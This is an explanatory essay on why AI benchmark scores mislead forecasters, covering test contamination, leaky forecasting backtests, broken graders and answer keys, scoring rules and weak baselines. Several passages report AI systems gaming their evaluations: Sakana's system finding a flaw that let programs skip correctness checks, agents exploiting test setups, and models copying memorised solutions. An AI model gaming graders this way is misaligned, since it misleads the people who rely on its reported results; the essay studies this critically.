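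The largest drop was 8 points, from GSM8K to GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops. The relationship was only moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only part of the difference.

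Even the affected models did not get their high scores through memorisation alone. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it kept at least 89% of its original score. Guessing could explain almost none of that, because the answer can be any whole number.

The leading models may have done well because their developers removed GSM8K from the training data, or because they could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can have the test in its training data and still score just as well on new questions, so a good result on GSM1k would show that the ability is real but not that the training data was clean.

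### Questions from after the training data ends

Regular competitions provide new questions, so testers don't have to write their own. Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, keeps old problems online with their dates. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 easily solved Codeforces problems from before September 2021, when its training data ended, but struggled with later ones.

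A sudden decline in performance at the end of the training data is much better evidence of memorisation than a gradual one, which could mean that the contests had become harder. The organisers had no reason to change their problems at that moment. But the decline was a poor guide to how later models would perform. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had reached the 89th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests.

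Tests of this kind also go out of date, because a problem too recent for one model's training data may be in the next model's. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, has this weakness because the fixes are public. First Proof tried to avoid it by using research problems whose solutions its mathematicians had not yet published.

A shift in topic can also lower scores on recent questions, even if a model has memorised nothing. For example, a model trained before an election may lack information about who is in office, which will make its answers about government less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, cites a benchmark built from daily news. Models' accuracy on its true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

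A lower score on new questions can come from memorised answers to the old ones, a harder sample or unfamiliar topics, and one model's results are rarely enough to tell which. Testing models trained before either set was published can help rule out memorisation, but these models may be too weak to solve either set, and their knowledge of recent events is even more out of date. Randomly splitting one set of questions, as Kaggle does, avoids differences in difficulty and topic, but someone has to hide the second half before anyone trains on it.

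### Forecasting events that have already happened

The most reliable way to test a forecasting system is to record its predictions and wait for the outcomes. Because that can take months or years, researchers often ask about past events and try to stop the system from finding out what happened. They call this backtesting.

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, weigh reasons for and against an event, and give a probability (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*). Phan and colleagues tested it on 177 questions from Metaculus, where people publish forecasts, and let it use only articles dated before a set day. Its accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the combined forecasts of Metaculus users. They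 called this tie superhuman because, they argued, crowds beat nearly all individuals.

Commenters quickly objected in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. One of the bot's questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limited to pages from before October 2023. Google dated the first result to August 2022, but the article contained updates from April 2024. Another commenter pointed out that even unedited articles can leak the outcome, because search engines may give a higher rank to articles that proved right.

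GPT-4o also seemed to have more recent information than Phan and colleagues had assumed. They had put its knowledge cutoff at October 2023, and some of their questions concerned events from around then. The researcher Danny Halawi found that the model could identify who had become speaker of the US House of Representatives late that month, which was the subject of one question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that it also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November.

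A commenter called AdamK defended the bot, noting that its code also looked for tags showing when an article was last updated. The critic read the code and agreed, but doubted that the tags were reliable. Phan and colleagues also wrote in their announcement that they did not mean the bot was superhuman in every respect, and that it does poorly on very recent events.

These arguments showed that leakage was possible but not how much it mattered. Halawi ran the published code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

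| Questions | Bot | Crowd | Bot's improvement on 0.25, as a share of the crowd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 original | 0.093 | 0.095 | 101% |
| 324 newer | 0.195 | 0.141 | 50% |

The newer questions were probably harder, since the crowd also did worse on them, and the last column partly adjusts for this. Leakage may not have caused the whole difference, since the newer questions may also have covered topics that suited the bot less well. Halawi's test was also informal, but it is strong evidence against the original claim, because a bot that matched the crowd should not have fallen so far behind it.

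The original tie also depended partly on an adjustment to the bot's probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot's Brier score before the adjustment was 0.100, slightly worse than the crowd's. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch objects that the crowd's forecasts should have had the same adjustment. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and admits its conflict of interest, but the objection is fair.

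Some faults can be found without new questions or known outcomes. One LessWrong user asked the bot whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and got 35%. The bot gave 30% for the same question with a 2040 deadline, but a later deadline cannot make the event less likely.

### Why backtests leak

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that the choice of questions can reveal the answers even when the search engine and the model do not. Suppose researchers collect only questions whose answers are already known, and one of them is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Anyone who knows this rule can infer that the answer is yes, because a no could not be certain until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in an earlier dataset by Halawi's team had a flaw of this kind, as did at least 10% of those in another group's dataset.

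Questions written from old news articles have a different bias, because newspapers report events that happened more often than events that did not. On one such dataset, simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Many of the questions were also oddly specific, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Paleka and colleagues also found that later events can affect which pages a search engine selects. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about US politics, although the date became strongly linked to politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that models can't reliably pretend not to know an outcome, so telling them to ignore what they know doesn't solve the problem.

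A system can also match human forecasters by copying their predictions, which are often online. Luck can produce a high score too. If many questions depend on who wins an election, a system that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well or very badly, and the best performer among many systems may be one that guessed right. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that fixing these problems would lower the published scores, but they argue that nobody can trust the scores until the problems are ruled out.

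Backtests are hard to avoid in some fields. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines the use of language models to predict the economy from old central-bank statements. If a model was trained on later commentary, its forecast that inflation would rise after 2021 may come from that commentary rather than from the statement. Economic data arrive so slowly that comparing forecasts made with and without a suspect model may not show whether this happened.

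Metaculus avoids leakage by asking bots about events that have not happened yet. It compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters in each quarter from the third of 2024 to the second of 2025. The professionals were ahead in all four, though in one the lead was small enough that it could have been luck. In spring 2026 a bot came 33rd among 1,130 people in a Metaculus tournament, but in May the professionals were still ahead of every individual bot on the Metaculus leaderboard.

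Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its test of questions about future events. The 2024 claim therefore looks premature by about two years. It was meant to rebut Nate Silver's guess that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away, which was a much larger error.

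The ForecastBench result has two weak points of its own. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, notes that the superforecasters made their predictions two years earlier, on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both objections would apply whoever made them. A new contest would address them if superforecasters and AI systems predicted the same future events and the AI systems couldn't see market prices.

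## Audits of training data, test questions and graders

A retest can show that a score falls without showing why. To find the cause, someone has to read the questions, check the answer key, run the grading code and search the training data for copies of the test. These audits have undermined some capability claims, but they have also found models losing points for correct answers. Audits of SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding ability, did both.

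### How SWE-bench grades a repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software from 12 open-source projects. For each task, the model gets a user's description of a problem and a copy of the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and has to change the code to fix the problem.

The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to confirm that the fix has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

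The projects' own programmers wrote these tests, often to check one particular fix, so the tests may require details that the description leaves out. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user reports that a program ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model has to add a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers chose in a discussion the model can't see.

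OpenAI asked 93 developers to screen 1,699 tasks for faults of this kind. Three people labelled each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new test had a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. The original test had understated the model's programming ability.

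### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A forecaster could have concluded that coding ability was levelling off. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

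The auditors found material flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the tasks they reviewed. In 49 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covers a single bug, but the task's tests cover three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

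If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The slowdown at around 80% may therefore have been due more to the test than to the models.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model kept failing. Such an audit is better at finding tests that reject working code than tests that accept bad code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, provides some evidence about the second problem. METR showed AI-written repairs that had passed the grader to maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as poor style, so the rejected repairs were not necessarily all faulty.

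OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an "edit_only" setting that the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and the approximate software version that introduced it, so its training data probably included the project's later release notes.

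To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for up to 15 rounds each. All three models reproduced reference fixes or other exact details from memory for at least some tasks. Claude repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave the exact fix for a rule about usernames from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 had seen the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, another model checked the strongest examples for hints.

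One of the two faults raises scores and the other lowers them. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, and it solves 31 of the 82 flawed tasks from memory.

| | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 400 of 500 | 80.0% |
| Without the 31 remembered answers | 369 of 500 | 73.8% |
| On the 418 other tasks only | 369 of 418 | 88.3% |

The reported 80% overstates how much of this test the model can solve without remembered answers, and understates how often it can fix a fairly described bug. Even the 88.3% may be too high, since the model could have remembered some of the other tasks too. Outsiders can't do this calculation for real models because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

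OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in ability, and it stopped reporting scores. The evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion, because OpenAI showed that models remembered some tasks but did not report how many each model remembered or how much this added to its score. As with GSM1k, a model that has seen a test may still do just as well on fresh questions.

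### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks, then put them through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Many had the same faults as before, with tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and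 the agents in 4.1%.

The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but if 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Tests that checked too little could explain about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. The model passed the rest even though reviewers considered their tests unfair. It may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements, or the reviewers may have been too harsh.

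When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted alongside its SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen signs of memorisation, according to Ganhotra. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions instead of working them out.

An earlier audit by Datacurve found that the SWE-bench Pro grader rejected good code (25% false negatives) more often than it accepted bad code (8% false positives). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* puts total grading errors at about a third of the attempts reviewed. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark, so it had a reason to look for faults, but OpenAI also found problems, later estimating that about 30% of tasks were broken.

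These findings don't show how much of the 57-point rise was real. The faulty tests were present from the start, so they can't easily explain the rise. Memorisation and copying could explain part of it, because newer models may have seen more of the solutions or be better at finding them. But better programming ability would also raise scores, and the audit did not separate these causes.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

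A grader that makes few mistakes can still badly distort results when a system searches for the highest score. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster versions of the small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that these programs ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than the usual software.

Programmers who tried the published code soon found that some of it did not work as described. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, reported that one program listed as 150 times faster was three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the checking code that let some programs avoid the correctness test. It apologised and said it would revise its results. This removed the most impressive speedups, which had first drawn people's attention, but did not invalidate every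 speedup.

Grader errors collect among the top results, as luck does in the winner's curse. Suppose a system writes 10,000 programs, and the grader wrongly accepts ten that appear to run 100 times faster. If no valid program is more than five times faster, the ten best results are all false, even though the grader was wrong about only one program in a thousand.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that faulty tasks and graders could make an AI agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms. On TAU-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the grader counted an empty reply as a success when the right response was to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing would score 38% on the airline tasks. A forecaster who takes zero as the floor will overrate a model that scores 50% on those tasks,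 because it is only 12 points above the agent that does nothing.

Hamin and Edelman found in the US government's logs that agents had exploited weaknesses in test setups on several other benchmarks. The risk probably grows as models become more capable, since a model that is better at finding flaws in software will also be better at finding them in a grader.

### Wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice tests can be graded with just an answer key, but the key can be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes, and found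 that the key was wrong in all 63 and the models were right in 61.

One question is about how importing an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

Checking only the keys that every model disagrees with misses many errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys, and all 12 models had disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. With the 29 new errors that Yue and Vance found, at least 114 keys were wrong, or 2.1% of the questions, and there are probably more. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 98% against the original keys. A score of 99.5% would suggest that the model had memorised them, much as GPT-5.2's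 success on nearly impossible coding tasks revealed memorisation.

Agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 64% to 74% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 26%. The audit also flagged 134 questions on which the models' usable answers all matched each other but not the key, but a person still has to check each one.

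These errors matter most when scores are high. A few wrong keys made little difference when models scored 50% on MMLU, but once several models score above 90%, wrong keys can account for a large share of the remaining "mistakes", and small score differences between models may not reflect any difference in ability.

### Test questions in the training data

In July 2026 a group of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, a language model for German and English. They said it had the best overall scores of any fully open model, meaning one whose developers publish the training data and methods as well as the model. Users soon found rephrased questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, in the training data.

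Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that they included GPQA's test questions by accident. They had built a practice set by rephrasing the training questions of 25 benchmarks. Many benchmarks come with training questions for developers to use. GPQA has only test questions, but they are posted online under the default label "train", and the team's software selected questions by label. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

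Droste and colleagues had tracked the model's scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, the score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the later part of training. That 11-point gain looked normal because the model also gained 18.3 points on a coding test and 9.0 on a science and mathematics test over the same period.

The contamination may have caused all of that gain or very little of it. GPQA has four choices per question, so guessing would earn 25%. The retained share of the above-chance score is therefore (32.3 − 25) ÷ (43.4 − 25), or about 40%, if contamination caused the whole gain, and 100% if it caused none. To find out, the team would have had to retrain the model without the questions, and it withdrew the score instead.

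They also removed GPQA, along with a group of tests that had included it, from the averages for all 16 models they had compared. Soofi S kept its place in the rankings. Its English average was 70.1 in the original announcement and 77.3 in the revised report, but the two averages cover different tests and are not comparable. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) adds that one of the project's partners confirmed the results with questions it had kept private. That is useful evidence, though the partner was not neutral.

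People found the problem because the training data was public, which it isn't for most models. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most developers publish no figures on how much of a test appears in their training data. Outsiders can't measure this overlap without the data, but they can sometimes infer it from a model's behaviour, as researchers did when Alibaba's Qwen models completed mathematics problems from partial text. A lack of reported contamination is therefore weak evidence that a closed model is uncontaminated, and an open project that reports contamination may be no more contaminated than its rivals.

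Some developers disclose contamination themselves. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a private test called CursorBench. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that it had accidentally trained the model on an old copy of its own codebase, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the test. It called the exact effect "unclear" and left the score out of the announcement, but a caption on its product page lists CursorBench among the model's results. Cursor has since moved to a new version of the test, on which it reports 48.6% for the later Grok 4.7.

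Keeping the test private did not prevent this leak, because the company that owned the test also helped train the model. No outsider could have found the leak. Forecasters should not assume that a private test is uncontaminated, especially when its owner is selling the model.

Even a model with clean training data can find test answers if it can search the web, and an audit of the training data would not detect this. According to *Search time Contamination*, AI agents found test questions with their answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, for about 3% of the questions on three popular benchmarks, including GPQA. This could raise a score by up to three points, which is too little to overturn a large claim but enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

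### Scores from developers and from outsiders

A developer and an outside tester can honestly report very different scores for what seems to be the same model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record result for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them private. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, measured a much lower score for the released version of o3 in April 2025.

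The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the company had tuned it for everyday use. OpenAI had probably also allowed more computing time per problem, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. The December claim was about what a system could do with a lot of computing time, while the April result was about what customers would get. A forecaster might reasonably care about either, but it was a mistake to read the December result as a description of the product. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, which became widely known only after the announcement. Nobody has shown that this raised o3's score.

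A model's score also depends on the tools around it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software that fed it the code and carried out its edits. The Center for AI Safety gives every model the same simple tools to make comparisons fairer, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains, but a common setup may suit some models better than others.

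A small fault in the test setup can even hide an ability almost completely. When Droste and colleagues first tested Soofi S on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 9.8% because their software cut off long answers before the model had finished. When they allowed longer answers, it scored 79.4%. A low score from an outside tester therefore needs as much checking as a high score from a developer.

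Llama 4 is a less innocent case, because Meta later admitted to raising its scores with unreleased versions. At launch, Meta advertised a rating that put the model near the top of LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this in its launch materials, but many readers assumed the rating applied to the model they could download. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

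*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before launching Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would still exceed that version's true rating by about two standard errors on average, or about 20 points if the standard error is 10, because of the winner's curse.

LMArena disputed parts of the paper and argued that new votes after a model's release correct for this kind of luck. That seems right, but a company that tries many versions can also find one that voters actually prefer, perhaps because it is friendlier or writes longer answers. New voters will prefer it too, though that preference may have little to do with how capable the model is.

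### Scoring rules and sudden jumps

A scoring rule can distort the trend that forecasters try to extrapolate, even when every answer is marked correctly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small language models and appear in larger ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. This suggested that nobody could predict what the next generation of models could do.

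*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step problem only if all ten steps are right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it will solve the whole problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on ten-step problems |
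|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement on single steps looks like a sudden jump on whole problems. If a problem has ten steps and every one must be right, raising accuracy per step from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.02 points to the final score, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds about 6.6. Small tests exaggerate the jump because a model with a weak ability often scores zero on them. A model that solves 0.1% of problems will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

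Schaeffer and colleagues supported the argument with real models. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly with size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

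Jason Wei, the lead researcher on the 2022 paper, replied that strict scoring is often the right choice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and partial credit doesn't help someone who needs the right answer. This is a good defence of the claim that large models can do useful things that small ones can't, but a weaker defence of the claim that nobody could have predicted the change, since accuracy on single steps might have given some warning.

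The choice of scoring rule still matters for much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and closely related questions. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone planning to let a model work unsupervised.

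Some jumps in performance remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until a model's prediction error fell below a certain point, then began to improve. The pattern remained under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules create every jump. A forecaster who sees a flat line near zero should look for a finer measure before concluding that a model is making no progress, though even a finer measure will sometimes give no warning.

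## Reruns against stronger baselines

Even when the test is sound and the score is correct, a new method can look better than it is if it was compared with a weak baseline. Researchers can check this by rerunning the baseline more carefully or by trying a simple method that the original paper left out.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each scores 80% on average across its possible settings, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries 100 settings for its own method and keeps the best, but runs the rival once with the default settings. The team's method will score about 85% and the rival about 80%. If the variation between settings is due to luck, the five-point gap will disappear on new questions, an example of the winner's curse. But if some settings really are better, the team's method will keep scoring about 85% on retests, and only someone who tunes the rival will discover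 that the new method added nothing.

A comparison can also be unequal in accuracy, computing time or number of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes papers in which a newly trained model gets many attempts at each problem and the original model gets only a few, so some of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

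### Faster solutions to fluid equations

Engineers predict how air flows over a wing by solving partial differential equations on a grid of points. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answers faster, and have reported speedups from less than twofold to a millionfold.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for fairly comparing a neural network with a standard method. The two must be compared at either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that problem. A paper that broke either rule had a weak baseline. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on fluid-related equations, 60 (79%) had a weak baseline, 14 made fair comparisons and two were doubtful.

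The most cited of these papers introduced the Fourier neural operator and described it as up to 1,000 times faster than traditional solvers. In one comparison, the network took 0.005 seconds and the solver took 2.2 seconds, or 440 times as long. But the solver was using a 256 × 256 grid and producing a more accurate answer than the network. If accuracy isn't matched, a solver on a coarse grid could be hundreds of times faster than the same solver on a fine one. McGreivy and Hakim reduced an efficient solver's accuracy to match the network's, and the network's speed advantage fell to a factor of 7, even though the network ran on a graphics chip and the solver on a laptop.

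A sevenfold speedup may still be useful, but the network first needs training data, which usually comes from a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim give a formula for the number of runs, N, needed to recover that cost:

N = (C_data + C_train) ÷ (t × (1 − 1/s))

Here C_data and C_train are the times needed to generate the data and train the network, t is the standard solver's time per run, and s is the speedup. Suppose data and training take ten hours in total. With the original figures (t = 2.2 seconds, s = 440), the network makes up those ten hours after about 16,400 runs. At equal accuracy (t = 0.035 seconds, s = 7), it takes 1.2 million runs.

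McGreivy and Hakim reran ten papers' comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method beat the network. One network had appeared two to three times faster than an older method at solving the Poisson equation, which describes quantities such as pressure, but it was about 1,000 times slower than a better standard method.

The reruns mostly covered highly cited papers on simple shapes, where standard methods are strong, so seven in ten may be too high for the whole field. The 79% also depends on the reviewers' judgement of which methods count as efficient. The reviewers emailed the papers' authors to check these judgements. Six of the 15 replies disagreed, and the reviewers changed six entries in response to the replies.

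They also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. Among the 76 papers that claimed a faster method, 80% mentioned speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. In a sample of 60 papers using a type of network known to be slower than standard methods, only 8% did. Forecasters who read only abstracts will therefore see mostly successes, many of them measured against weak baselines.

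### Simple rules left out

In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural networks for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could rerun only seven with reasonable effort, so their study doesn't show how the other 11 would have done. Simple methods, including the decades-old approach of recommending what people with similar tastes liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

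Aftershock prediction is a clearer case because the disputed score was correct. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks follow large earthquakes. Its AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for a traditional measure of stress. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random place with an aftershock above a random place without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

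The following year, Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that has two adjustable parameters. Its inputs are a place's distance from the main earthquake and how far the fault slipped. The network's score was unchanged, but it no longer beat the best simple method. DeVries and colleagues had already reported a hint of this: any of three simple stress measures could explain more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. Their work still showed that the traditional measure was a poor predictor, but it was weak evidence that earthquake forecasting needs deep learning.

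Biologists want to predict how a cell responds when they switch genes on or off, because testing every combination would take too long. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) compared deep-learning models, several of them trained on data from millions of cells, with simple rules. For pairs of genes, the rule added the two separate effects. If switching on gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and switching on gene B raises it by 1, the rule predicts that switching on both will raise it by 3. By design, the rule can't predict any interaction between genes, but none of the models beat it.

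Miller and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion later in 2025. They argued that common error measures favour predictions close to the average, and that deep-learning models beat simple baselines on better measures. If they are right, the models have learned something that the original comparison did not detect. But a developer who claims that a model predicts gene interactions should still have to show that it does better than adding up the genes' individual effects.

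### Random rewards

A surprising baseline came from research on training language models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them and rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those rewarded. In early 2025, many papers reported large gains from new versions of this method, often using small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

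*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigned rewards at random instead of using a checker, so a wrong answer was as likely to earn a reward as a right one. One of the paper's co-authors published the first results in May in an Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.8 points, and correct rewards raised it by 24.6. The paper followed in June and reported gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones after 300 training steps. Rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1 points.

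The same method mostly failed on models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues suggested that training had strengthened the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code while working through a problem, even though it couldn't run the code. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%. They did not claim that random rewards teach mathematics.

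Shao and colleagues trace the way random rewards strengthen particular habits to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far each round of training can change the probability of a word. The training method raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average and lowers the others, so without clipping, random pushes should cancel out. If the limit is 20% either way and random pushes lower a word's probability by more than that, clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. Above the upper limit, it does the reverse.

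Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the result with two words in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the two corrections roughly balance. A word with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this word never reaches its upper limit and can only be corrected upwards. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to do what it was already likely to do.

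When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, they did not get the same steady gain, though some runs improved by chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests, based on those runs, that clipping may make training more stable without being necessary for every gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

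Random rewards make a useful baseline, whatever the mechanism. A researcher who reports that a new training method adds 15 points to this model's score has not shown that the method works better than random rewards. Several methods, including one that trained on a single example, had looked impressive on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues found that two of them often did little for other model families.

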